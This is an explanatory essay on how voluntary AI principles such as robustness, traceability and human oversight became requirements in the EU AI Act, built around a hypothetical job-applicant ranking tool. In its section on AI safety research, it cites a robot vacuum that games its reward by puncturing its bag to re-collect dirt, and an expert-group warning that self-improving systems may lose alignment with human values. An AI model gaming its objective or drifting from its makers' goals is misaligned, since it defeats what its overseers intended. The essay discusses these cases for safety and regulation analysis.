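# How robustness, reproducibility and traceability went from voluntary AI principles to binding EU law

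## How a voluntary principle becomes a legal duty in the EU

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most other systems face light duties or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

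Many of the ideas in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) are older than the Act. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers, companies and governments published lists of voluntary principles for AI. Under these principles, systems should be robust (they keep performing when conditions change), reproducible (the same procedure gives the same result), traceable (people can find out afterwards how the system produced an output) and under human oversight. The lists rarely specified what developers had to do. In April 2019, a panel appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to Recital 7 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the rules for high-risk systems should take those guidelines into account.

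A developer could ignore the guidelines without legal penalty, but ignoring the Act can lead to a fine. A principle passes through several documents by different authors before it becomes a working rule, and at each step an author can define a word precisely, give it a new meaning or drop it.

### From principle to presumption

The voluntary principle of human oversight, for example, is a wish that people should stay in charge of the machines they use. Nobody enforces it, and two companies can both endorse it while building quite different products.

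The principle next becomes a broad legal requirement. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, but it does not specify what the screen should show or how quickly a system must stop. This breadth is deliberate. The European Commission explained in its reply to a recent inquiry by the European Ombudsman that EU product laws have followed a "New Approach" since 1985, in which the law contains only "essential requirements" and technical standards supply the detail.

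To get those standards, the Commission sends the European standards bodies a formal order called a standardisation request. It sent one for AI to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations, in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it with an amended request in June 2025. The Commission's public guide to AI standards lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The list has no separate entry for reproducibility or for the goals a system pursues.

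A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, then writes the harmonised standards, which are European standards that support an EU law at the Commission's request. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they do not vote or draft. The committee must produce standards that engineers can build to and assessors can check. For human oversight, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls for a method more than a list of devices. The JRC wanted the standard to set out how a provider selects oversight measures, builds them in and tests whether they work, because no standard could prescribe the right measures for every system. The JRC also ruled out a document that contains only recommendations, because it could not be used for the next legal step.

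A harmonised standard has special effect under the Act only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. This is true even if CEN and CENELEC have already published the standard and companies are using it. Before publishing the reference, the Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its request to the standards bodies. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard falls short of the essential requirements, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. These checks matter because the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law although private bodies write them. The Court expected the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail.

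A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that its system is assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers unless an authority proves otherwise. An annex to each cited standard shows which of the Act's requirements its clauses cover. Following a standard on oversight therefore creates no presumption that the system meets the accuracy requirements.

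### Where the penalties begin

A company first risks a fine at the second of these steps, the legal requirement. It can be fined for breaching the Act, but not merely for departing from a standard. Article 99, in the amended text given in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, caps fines for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the cap is therefore €30 million.

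According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated 2026), the chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but the high-risk rules that cover hiring, which the EU postponed partly because the standards were late, apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 14 imposes no duty on sellers of hiring tools, so nobody can be fined under the Act for selling one that fails to meet it, though data protection and employment law already apply to such tools.

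Following a standard stays optional throughout. A provider may ignore it and show in some other way that its system meets the Act, at the price of losing the presumption and having to argue its own case. How optional this feels to a small software company is another matter. In recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, the legislators gave the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. That would be odd if companies could easily do without them. In practice the standard is likely to settle what most providers do, which is why its wording deserves nearly as much attention as the wording of the law. (The Act also has a fallback: under certain conditions the Commission may write "common specifications" itself.)

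### Why the Act resembles product-safety law

The same system of essential requirements and harmonised standards governs toys, lifts and medical devices. Recital 9 of the Act places the high-risk rules within this family of laws, known as the New Legislative Framework. The motive was partly commercial. Some member states were already considering their own rules, and according to recital 3, differing national rules could split the EU's single market. Product law offered a tested solution, because a product that meets one set of requirements can be sold in every member state.

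A product law has to make someone responsible for the product. Under the AI Act that is mainly the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties. A product law also has to establish what the product is for, because a product that is safe for one use may be unsuitable for another. The Act calls the use specified by the provider the intended purpose. Finally, there has to be a check before sale that the system meets the requirements, which is called the conformity assessment. For hiring tools, Article 43 lets the provider carry out this check without an outside body.

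The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online edition of the Act's classification rules, sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. The first applies to an AI system that is a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an independent check before sale. The second applies to a system meant for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education or credit scoring. Such a system is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

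The fit with product law is imperfect. The JRC pointed out that assessing risks to fundamental rights is new to product standards. A laboratory can test whether a small part comes off a toy, but it has no comparable test for an unfair rejection. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, identified by other scholars: the Act assumes separate products with stable risks and fixed roles for each company, while AI agents, which plan and carry out series of actions through other software, can change their behaviour while in use. The paper still treats the product-law approach as workable for most agents, but argues that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

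### A tool that shortlists job applicants

This section uses a hypothetical example in which a software firm sells a hiring tool to a chain of shops. The chain advertises a job and 1,000 people apply. The tool scores and ranks the applications, then passes the top 100 to the chain's recruiters. The recruiters can reorder the shortlist or open the other 900 applications, but they seldom do because they already have 100 candidates who seem suitable. The software firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The firm's instructions state that the tool's intended purpose is to help recruiters find the applicants best able to do the job.

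This tool is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes almost the same product, which scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. It is high-risk despite that discretion, because the scores remain a main input to the decision. *Employment Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, draws on the Commission's draft guidelines on classification to warn employers not to assume that adding a "human in the loop" changes the outcome. The Commission does exempt software that only schedules interviews, or only confirms from an official register that an applicant belongs to the bar, since neither affects who gets the job. The invented tool could hardly claim an exemption anyway, because profiling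 rules one out and scoring individuals on their likely performance at work is a standard case of profiling.

### Goals, oversight and engineering quality

Requirements that bind the software firm can differ in what they make it do. A rule about the hiring tool might govern what the tool is designed to aim for when it ranks people, or whether people can watch the tool, overrule it and stop it. Or it might govern only how well the tool is engineered, meaning how accurately, consistently and securely it does its task, regardless of whether the task is worthwhile.

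These distinctions come from AI safety research. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a post that divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, later drew on that division for its own map of the research. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates the division with a robot vacuum cleaner. The designers reward the robot for collecting dirt, and it learns to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. This is a specification problem because the reward did not capture what the designers wanted. If the robot breaks a vase, an object absent from its training, that is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the robot's behaviour and safely switch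 it off.

The 2018 division had precursors. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) separated the question "Did I build the system right?" from "Did I build the right system?", and also asked whether people could still fix a system they had built wrong. The vocabulary has changed since 2018. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "assurance" for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as expected, which is broader than human control. It also cautions that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, the most advanced AI systems have, so most research in practice studies behaviour. The 2018 division is best read as history, but it remains useful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, still distinguishes specification problems from robustness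 problems and calls robustness "often necessary but not sufficient for safety".

The question of goals is simpler for the hiring tool than for a chatbot, because somebody at the software firm chose what the tool should learn to predict. Suppose they chose the chain's past hiring decisions, so the tool gives high scores to people the chain's recruiters would have picked. Those recruiters tended to pass over applicants who had taken several years out to raise children, and the tool now does the same. When the firm changes the layout of all 1,000 applications and runs the tool again, 98 of the 100 shortlisted names stay the same. The tool also predicts the recruiters' choices very accurately. It is well engineered, but its shortlist does not fit its intended purpose. Making the tool more robust would only make it exclude the same parents more consistently.

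Now suppose the firm picks a better target, job performance, and the tool has learned to predict it well. But the software misreads applications laid out in two columns and loses the dates of previous jobs. This engineering failure puts an applicant who should have ranked 40th in 400th place, even though the firm chose the right target.

Oversight can also fail when the rest of the system works. A recruitment tool might have the right target and read every layout, but deliver 100 names with no scores, no reasons and no way to see the other 900. Its shortlists may be excellent for months. If an update then damages the ranking, the recruiters have no way to notice, and even if they did, they would have to telephone the software firm to stop the tool.

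Some rules do not fall neatly on one side. A log of the tool's decisions is engineering, but its main use may be to let people check the tool. Accuracy is harder to place because it depends on what the tool's output is compared with. Using past hiring decisions as the benchmark rewards the wrong target, whereas using how well people later do the job begins to test the tool's goals. The Act's drafters recognised in Recital 12 that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose of the AI system". But a recital only helps to interpret the law and creates no duty, so the articles and the standards determine whether anyone has to close that gap.

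Checking which faulty tools could satisfy a clause shows what it governs. If the tool that copies the old recruiters' habits could meet the clause in full, the clause does not govern goals. If the tool that returns 100 unexplained names could meet it in full, it does not govern human oversight. If both tools could meet it and only the tool that mishandles two columns would fail, it governs only engineering quality.

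## The early principles and the EU expert group's guidelines, 2017–2019

In January 2017 AI researchers, company heads and philosophers met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles for AI. In May 2019 the governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted their own set. Neither list has legal force. Both cover safety and responsibility, but they describe quite different risks from AI.

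### What Asilomar and the OECD asked for

Unlike most later lists, the Asilomar principles directly address a system's goals. Under Principle 10, on value alignment, designers should make sure that highly autonomous systems' "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values". Under Principle 16, on human control, humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and should also choose the objectives.

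The last five principles, reprinted in a California resolution available on LegiScan, concern the long term. Principle 21 calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each improved version does the same.

None of this gives an engineer specific steps to follow. "Assured" is a strong word, and nobody in 2017 knew how to give such an assurance, nor does anybody now for the most advanced systems. But the people at Asilomar were thinking well beyond the products of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the American non-profit that organised the meeting, mentions thousands of signatures within weeks. It also links to a panel called "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?", where Elon Musk, Demis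 Hassabis of DeepMind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn discussed what might follow if AI reached human level.

The OECD's principles of 2019 read more like a specification for ordinary products. AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", and should keep working properly under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. To that end, the organisations involved should ensure the traceability of "datasets, processes and decisions", so that people can later analyse what the system did and answer questions about it. The principles do not cover superintelligence or self-improvement. The OECD at that time defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", which leaves little question about the system's goals because people have already set them.

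The difference matters for the hiring tool from the previous section, which learned to copy the recruiters' habit of passing over parents. Value alignment is the right concept for that fault, but a program that sorts applications is probably not "highly autonomous", so the Asilomar principle may not cover it. The OECD's traceability clause does cover it, and an investigator who could trace the training data would find that the software firm had used the chain's past hiring decisions as its target. The clause would not oblige the firm to pick a better target, though a critic could cite the OECD's separate principle on fairness.

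The OECD has since changed its text twice. In November 2023 its members replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", which allows for a system that has learned an objective from its data without anyone choosing it. On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the principles themselves to reflect developments including generative AI (OECD, 2024). The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024) lists safety, privacy, intellectual property and information integrity as the subjects that gained most, and reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, endorse the revised principles.

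Under the main clause on human oversight added in 2024, people should have the means to override a system, repair it or safely take it out of service if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The ministers also moved traceability from the principle on robustness to the one on accountability. That seems the better place for it, since a record of how a system reached its decisions helps people find out who is responsible but does not make the system more robust. The oversight clause came too late to shape the AI Act's original text, because the European Parliament had already voted on the Act by May 2024.

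### What the surveys counted

By 2019 there were so many lists of this kind that researchers began to count them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), collected 84 documents and sorted their contents into eleven groups of principles. Transparency appeared in the most documents, 73, followed by justice and fairness with 68. Safety and human control have no groups of their own. Safety is included with security and the avoidance of harm under non-maleficence, which appears in 60 documents, and the group nearest to human control is freedom and autonomy, which appears in 34. Replicability, which is close to what other documents call reproducibility, is not among the eleven.

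For *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center examined a smaller sample of 36 prominent documents, including the Asilomar and OECD principles and the EU expert group's guidelines. They found the theme of safety and security in 81% of the documents and human control of technology in 69%. They grouped replicability with verifiability as one of several principles under accountability.

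Most sets of principles mentioned safety and many mentioned human control, but reproducibility was a minor concern. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the two teams chose different documents and defined their categories differently.

The counts also don't measure how much a document requires. In Fjeld's survey, a promise that a customer may ask a person to review a decision counts towards human control, and so does Asilomar's principle on delegating decisions to machines. Neither team had a category for the goal a system pursues. Fjeld's theme of promoting human values comes closest, but it mostly concerns whether AI benefits society rather than whether a given system pursues the right goal.

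### The expert group and its first draft

The European Commission wanted its own guidelines partly because so many others already existed. Nathalie Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, argues that having so many was good for debate but little help to a company in the EU that wanted to know which rules to follow. Smuha coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people that the Commission set up in June 2018. The group had six months to produce a draft and three more to finish it. It had to aim for consensus, but any member who disagreed could refuse to sign and could write a dissenting opinion.

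Some of the thinking from Asilomar reached this group through its members Jaan Tallinn and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The Future of Life Institute had interviewed Rossi about the Asilomar principles. Asilomar also influenced the group through AI4People, a project whose lead author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was a member too. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, took its five ethical principles from AI4People. The project had condensed six earlier lists, including Asilomar's, into the four classic principles of medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be fair. It then added "explicability", which covers both understanding a system and holding somebody to account for it.

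Reducing 23 principles and several other lists to five left out a good deal. Under "do no harm" the experts wrote about discrimination, vulnerable people, the misuse of data and the environment, but did not mention systems whose goals might drift from those of their makers. They left that subject to section 5.5, on "potential longer-term concerns", which opens by warning that the members had found it "highly controversial" and had not agreed on it.

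In section 5.5, the experts said that all AI of the day was specialised and needed engineers "to precisely specify its targets", but that this might change over a longer period. They argued that the worst scenarios might be very unlikely but could do great harm, so it made sense to keep them in view and to spend money on reducing the uncertainty. They gave three examples: machines with conscious experience, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision.

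In footnote 20, the experts warn that a self-improving system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". Each generation of the system builds the next, and nothing guarantees that the original goals will survive every redesign. Principle 22 from Asilomar addressed the same concern but did not give a reason for it. The experts added that existing systems did not yet have this problem.

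They were perhaps too little concerned about existing systems. The hiring tool went wrong even though it did not improve itself and its makers had specified its target precisely. The description of AI as specialised is also outdated, since one language model can now write code, summarise contracts and sort job applications.

A shorter remark in the expert group's draft, under human oversight, comes closer to the everyday problem: systems must continue to behave as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". The draft did not explain the phrase, but a feedback signal is information that shows a learning system, or the people running it, whether an output was right. While the software firm is building its hiring tool, it can compare every score with a past hiring decision. Once the tool is in use, the chain might hire ten of the 100 people on the shortlist and see how those ten get on,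 but it will learn nothing about how the 900 rejected applicants would have done. The tool could be badly wrong about them for years without any feedback to reveal it. A requirement to deal with this would have been demanding, and it would have applied to products already on sale in 2018.

### From ten requirements to seven

The draft contained ten requirements for trustworthy AI. After a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the group published its final text, with seven requirements, on 8 April 2019. A comparison of the headings shows that nearly all of the reduction came from merging related requirements.

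| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
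| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The new requirement on society and the environment included material that the draft had placed under "do good" and "do no harm". The group dropped "do good", leaving four principles. According to Smuha, whether to include "do good" was among the most disputed points.

Under its headings, the final text kept all four engineering and oversight terms. Reproducibility remained part of robustness, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that summarises the final text, lists it beside accuracy and reliability. Traceability, which the draft had treated as one of several technical methods for meeting the requirements, became part of the transparency requirement itself. The final text also added names for three arrangements for human oversight, ranging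 from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who decides whether to use the system at all.

The final text dropped the sentence about sparser feedback but kept a related idea in altered form. The draft had asked for more testing and stricter governance the more autonomy a system has, while the final text asks for them "the less oversight a human can exercise over an AI system". This rule is sensible, but because it concerns how much people watch a system, it doesn't replace the dropped sentence about what happens when they learn little from watching. Recruiters can look at every shortlist the tool produces and still not know whether it has rejected the right 900 people.

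The final text still addresses aims in its part on safety, which, like the draft, requires that a system do what it is "supposed to do" without causing harm. How much that demands depends on who decides what the system is supposed to do. The tool that copies old hiring decisions passes if it is judged against the software firm's design document, but fails if it is judged against its stated purpose of finding the applicants best able to do the job.

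The group also changed its definition of trustworthy AI. The draft had two components, "ethical purpose" (which included obeying the law) and technical robustness. Many commenters complained that the experts had confused ethics with law, and some suspected them of trying to substitute ethics for law. The group therefore formed what Smuha calls a small "legal task force" to review the text. In the final version, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and the experts repeated that they did not mean to discourage legislation.

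### What remained of the longer-term concerns

The expert group kept the passage on longer-term concerns as a single short paragraph but dropped the draft's suggestion of investing resources in the question. The paragraph still begins with specialised AI and engineers who specify targets, then acknowledges that "certain critical long-term concerns can be hypothesized". It keeps the draft's reference to unknown unknowns and "black swans" (very rare events with a very large effect) and concludes that the subject calls for regular assessment.

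The final guidelines moved the examples into a footnote. It lists general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI" as things that some people regard as long-term concerns, then adds that "many others believe these to be unrealistic". The guidelines also dropped the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its alignment with human values, so they don't explain why some experts worry about general AI.

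The whole list of critical concerns also moved. It was in the draft's first chapter, on ethical purpose, alongside the principles, but in the final text it comes at the very end, after the assessment list and next to some examples of the good that AI can do.

The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, wrote that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely" apart from a footnote. That is slightly overstated, because a paragraph remained, but the reasoning was gone. They also reported that Floridi and another member, the ethicist Virginia Dignum, had threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had helped to write the section, conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them.

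In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Floridi had argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that speculating about them distracted people from real problems with existing technology. Metzinger's case rests on the size of the harm, since even a small probability of an enormous harm can deserve some attention. The two therefore disagree partly about how small the probability is and partly about the drawbacks of discussing the scenarios. One paragraph and four footnotes would have taken up little of a document of some forty pages. But members who believed the scenarios were fantasy had reason to fear that including them would make readers take the rest of the document less seriously.

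Smuha confirms that the members debated general AI and artificial moral agents "until the last hour of the last meeting". Almost everyone accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but they could not agree on whether these two were such risks. Comments from the public split in the same way. Smuha also observes that members often did not divide by interest group on this question. That fits the report about Floridi and Dignum, who were both academics, and makes industry pressure a poor explanation for the loss of footnote 20.

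### The dispute over red lines

Industry's influence is a much better explanation for the removal of the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the document. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, to work out "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, the two produced a list that included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Numerous industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed.

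Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also a member, gave the journalists a similar account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby association Digitaleurope, had done most to play down the risks and remove the phrase. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the 52 members and three more from lobby associations, which gave industry half the seats. The campaign group Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* describes business representatives as a majority, which slightly overstates their share. Access Now, which also had a member in the group, complained that civil society had only a handful of seats.

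Both main witnesses were unhappy with the outcome, and the industry's side of the story is missing, but the published texts support part of what the witnesses said. All four subjects Metzinger mentioned appear in the December draft under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so at least some of the softening happened before the draft was published. The wording is also softer than a prohibition. On autonomous weapons, the experts described the danger of an uncontrollable arms race and backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position, but they also noted that such weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children.

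Smuha defends the procedure on the grounds that the group worked by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the rest, and that all 52 signed without a dissenting opinion. This is true, but consensus favours those who want to take something out over those who want to keep it in. Half the group could get two words removed just by continuing to object to them. Signing also did not mean much agreement on details, since the first page of the guidelines states that members do not necessarily endorse every sentence.

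Metzinger said flatly that the final text contained nothing non-negotiable, but this is open to argument. The group added a passage on trade-offs, quoted by Smuha, under which some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other interests. If a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the development or use of the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides from March 2019, which the European Parliament hosts. He wrote that there were no non-negotiable red lines any more and, directly underneath, that there could be situations without an acceptable trade-off.

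A red line prohibits a specific use, and anybody can check whether a company has crossed it. Under the passage on trade-offs, the company itself decides whether its product is unacceptable. A firm that wants to sell a facial recognition system will usually find some trade-off that it considers acceptable.

Metzinger's wider charge was "ethics washing", which he defined in the slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In a newspaper article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and dismissed the idea of trustworthy AI as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. The group had tried to meet that last objection with a paragraph explaining that the term covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine. In *The European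 Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on some passages towards the end, but none got into the final version.

In the same article, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject, and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. Haggstrom quotes him as calling their legal anchoring in European fundamental values "excellent" and considering the choice of abstract principles at least acceptable. But Metzinger thought the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. He repeated this mixed verdict at a conference covered by Times Higher Education, and in 2021 he told the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre that the basic European idea was still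 exactly right.

One strength of the final text is its detail. Klöver and Fanta, who criticised the process, found it "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes that had merely listed transparency, equality and responsibility. The third chapter turns each of the seven requirements into questions developers can ask about their own products. The members had wanted to test these questions on real cases before publishing them, but the deadline made that impossible. Companies tested the list in the second half of 2019 instead, and the group issued a revised version in July 2020.

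Access Now argued that the principles should be easier to turn into legislation than a code a company had written for itself, because the experts had derived them from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter already binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Access Now still considered the guidelines insufficient, and urged the Commission to draw the red lines that the group had not.

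Metzinger, Pachl and Access Now all agreed that legislation was needed, and the group as a whole soon came to the same view. Its second task was to advise the EU on policy. Klöver and Fanta reported that this work had stopped in November 2018 so that the ethics guidelines would be ready in time, a delay that suited Digitaleurope and its members. The policy recommendations came out in June 2019. According to Smuha, the group asked the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", and to consider making traceability, auditability and oversight before use compulsory for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

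## From guidelines to the AI Act, 2020–2024

In June 2019 the expert group had asked the EU to explore binding rules. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a non-binding consultation paper published on 19 February 2020, was the first official plan for such rules. It already contained most of what the Act now requires of high-risk systems. Over the next four years the EU institutions argued less about those requirements than about which uses to ban, which systems to cover and who should check them.

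### The White Paper's requirements

The Commission listed six kinds of requirement: training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and special rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Most of the list comes from the expert group's guidelines. The table shows where each of the group's seven requirements went.

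| Guidelines, 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | Act, 2024 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Article 14 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Article 15 |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data | Article 10 |
| Transparency | Record-keeping; information | Articles 11 to 13 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of training data | Part of Article 10 |
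| Societal and environmental well-being | No requirement | Voluntary codes, Article 95 |
| Accountability | No separate requirement | Part of Article 17, on quality management |

The expert group had wanted systems that do not discriminate. The Commission proposed reasonable measures to prevent discrimination, in particular a duty to train systems on data that sufficiently represent different groups, including both sexes and different ethnic groups. An inspector can check the data more easily than the fairness of an outcome, which people can dispute for years. But representative data do not guarantee a fair result. The hiring tool learned from the shop chain's past decisions. If those records included many parents, nearly all of them rejected, the tool would still pass parents over even though the data represented them well.

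Two considerations explain much of the Commission's selection. First, more than 350 organisations had tried out the expert group's assessment list, and their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight, so a new law could fill those gaps. Second, the Commission wanted to limit changes to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". This sensible rule would have excluded the expert group's longer-term concerns even if somebody had proposed including them, because nobody had a feasible way to keep a self-improving system's goals stable.

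The requirements would apply only to high-risk uses. A use would count as high-risk if it was in a listed sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the use itself was also risky. Hospital software that schedules appointments would meet the first condition but normally fail the second. Recruitment was an exception and would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector. Without this exception, the requirements might not have covered a shop chain's hiring tool, because the Commission did not mention retail among its sectors.

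The European Commission wrote one substantive sentence about the goals of AI systems, in a passage explaining what AI is: "Humans determine and programme the goals, which an AI system should optimise for." This is true of the hiring tool, but it does not help the rejected parents, because somebody at the software firm chose the wrong goal. If people have already set the goal, a rule about goals looks unnecessary, and a regulator only has to worry about how well the system pursues it. A footnote on record-keeping does suggest documenting what a model is to optimise for, but the firm could comply by writing down "past hiring decisions" without changing the tool.

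Two months later, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, both ethicists from the expert group, reviewed the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They thought its strongest proposal was a conformity assessment before sale, and they welcomed its emphasis on trustworthiness, its attention to climate change and its mention of risks to mental health, but they had hoped for much more. The Commission had not waited for the group's final results or sent its members a copy, and the two ethicists thought it had "purged" the document of any substantive ethical position. They pointed out that governments and companies could use a robust, reliable and largely transparent system for purposes the Commission would reject. They also found the split between high-risk and low-risk sectors too coarse, because a successful application soon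 spreads to uses its makers did not plan.

The Commission conceded that its pre-sale check might not suit every requirement, such as the duty to inform users, and that systems that keep learning might need repeated checks.

### ALTAI, the voluntary branch

On 17 July 2020, while the Commission was turning some of the guidelines into law, the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire covering all seven requirements. According to the web edition of *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the trial led the experts to shorten the list, separate legal obligations from recommendations and cut adjectives that companies could interpret as they liked. Reproducibility stayed under robustness, and traceability under transparency.

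A company fills in the questionnaire itself, ideally with a team that includes developers, lawyers and the staff who will work with the system. It then receives recommendations and a chart of how well it believes it meets each requirement. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, only the company sees these results, and the experts do not guarantee that a system with good marks meets the requirements. There was also no certificate to show customers, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted in *AI Update EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020).

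ALTAI therefore covers more than the law does, but has much less force. Any company can use it for any system, and it includes the effects on society that the White Paper's requirements left out. However, the software firm could answer the fairness questions honestly, discover that its tool passes over parents, and keep selling it without telling the shop chain. In the White Paper, the Commission had suggested a stricter voluntary quality label for systems that were not high-risk, with conditions that would bind any company that chose to use it. The 2021 proposal contained voluntary codes of conduct instead.

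### What researchers on catastrophic risk asked for

In June 2020 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies threats to the survival of humanity, published six academics' response to the White Paper. *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) is mostly about ordinary engineering. It mentions advanced systems that are "difficult to understand and control" in a long list of concerns that also includes traffic safety and badly paid work. Its main advice is to keep the Commission's framework and not weaken it.

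They wanted the Commission to define a system as robust if it copes with errors (safety) and attacks (security) in practice, not because it was designed to. Companies would then have to show robustness through tests before launch and at intervals afterwards, rather than through design documents. They also wanted rules that would stop some systems from operating when an input or output fell outside a predefined safe range. Where mistakes are hard to reverse, they thought it was not enough to check for anomalies and repair the damage afterwards.

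Testing one product at a time can also miss what they called "systemic" safety risk. A share-trading program may be safe on its own, yet many such programs reacting to one another can cause a flash crash, in which prices collapse within minutes. They therefore argued that assessors should not test closely connected systems in isolation.

Belfield and colleagues pressed most firmly for independent testing centres to assess high-risk systems before sale. They gave three reasons why self-assessment would fail: small firms would have to build their own assessment systems, developers are often not experts in the risks they create, and companies such as Volkswagen and Boeing had shown what can happen when firms mark "their own homework".

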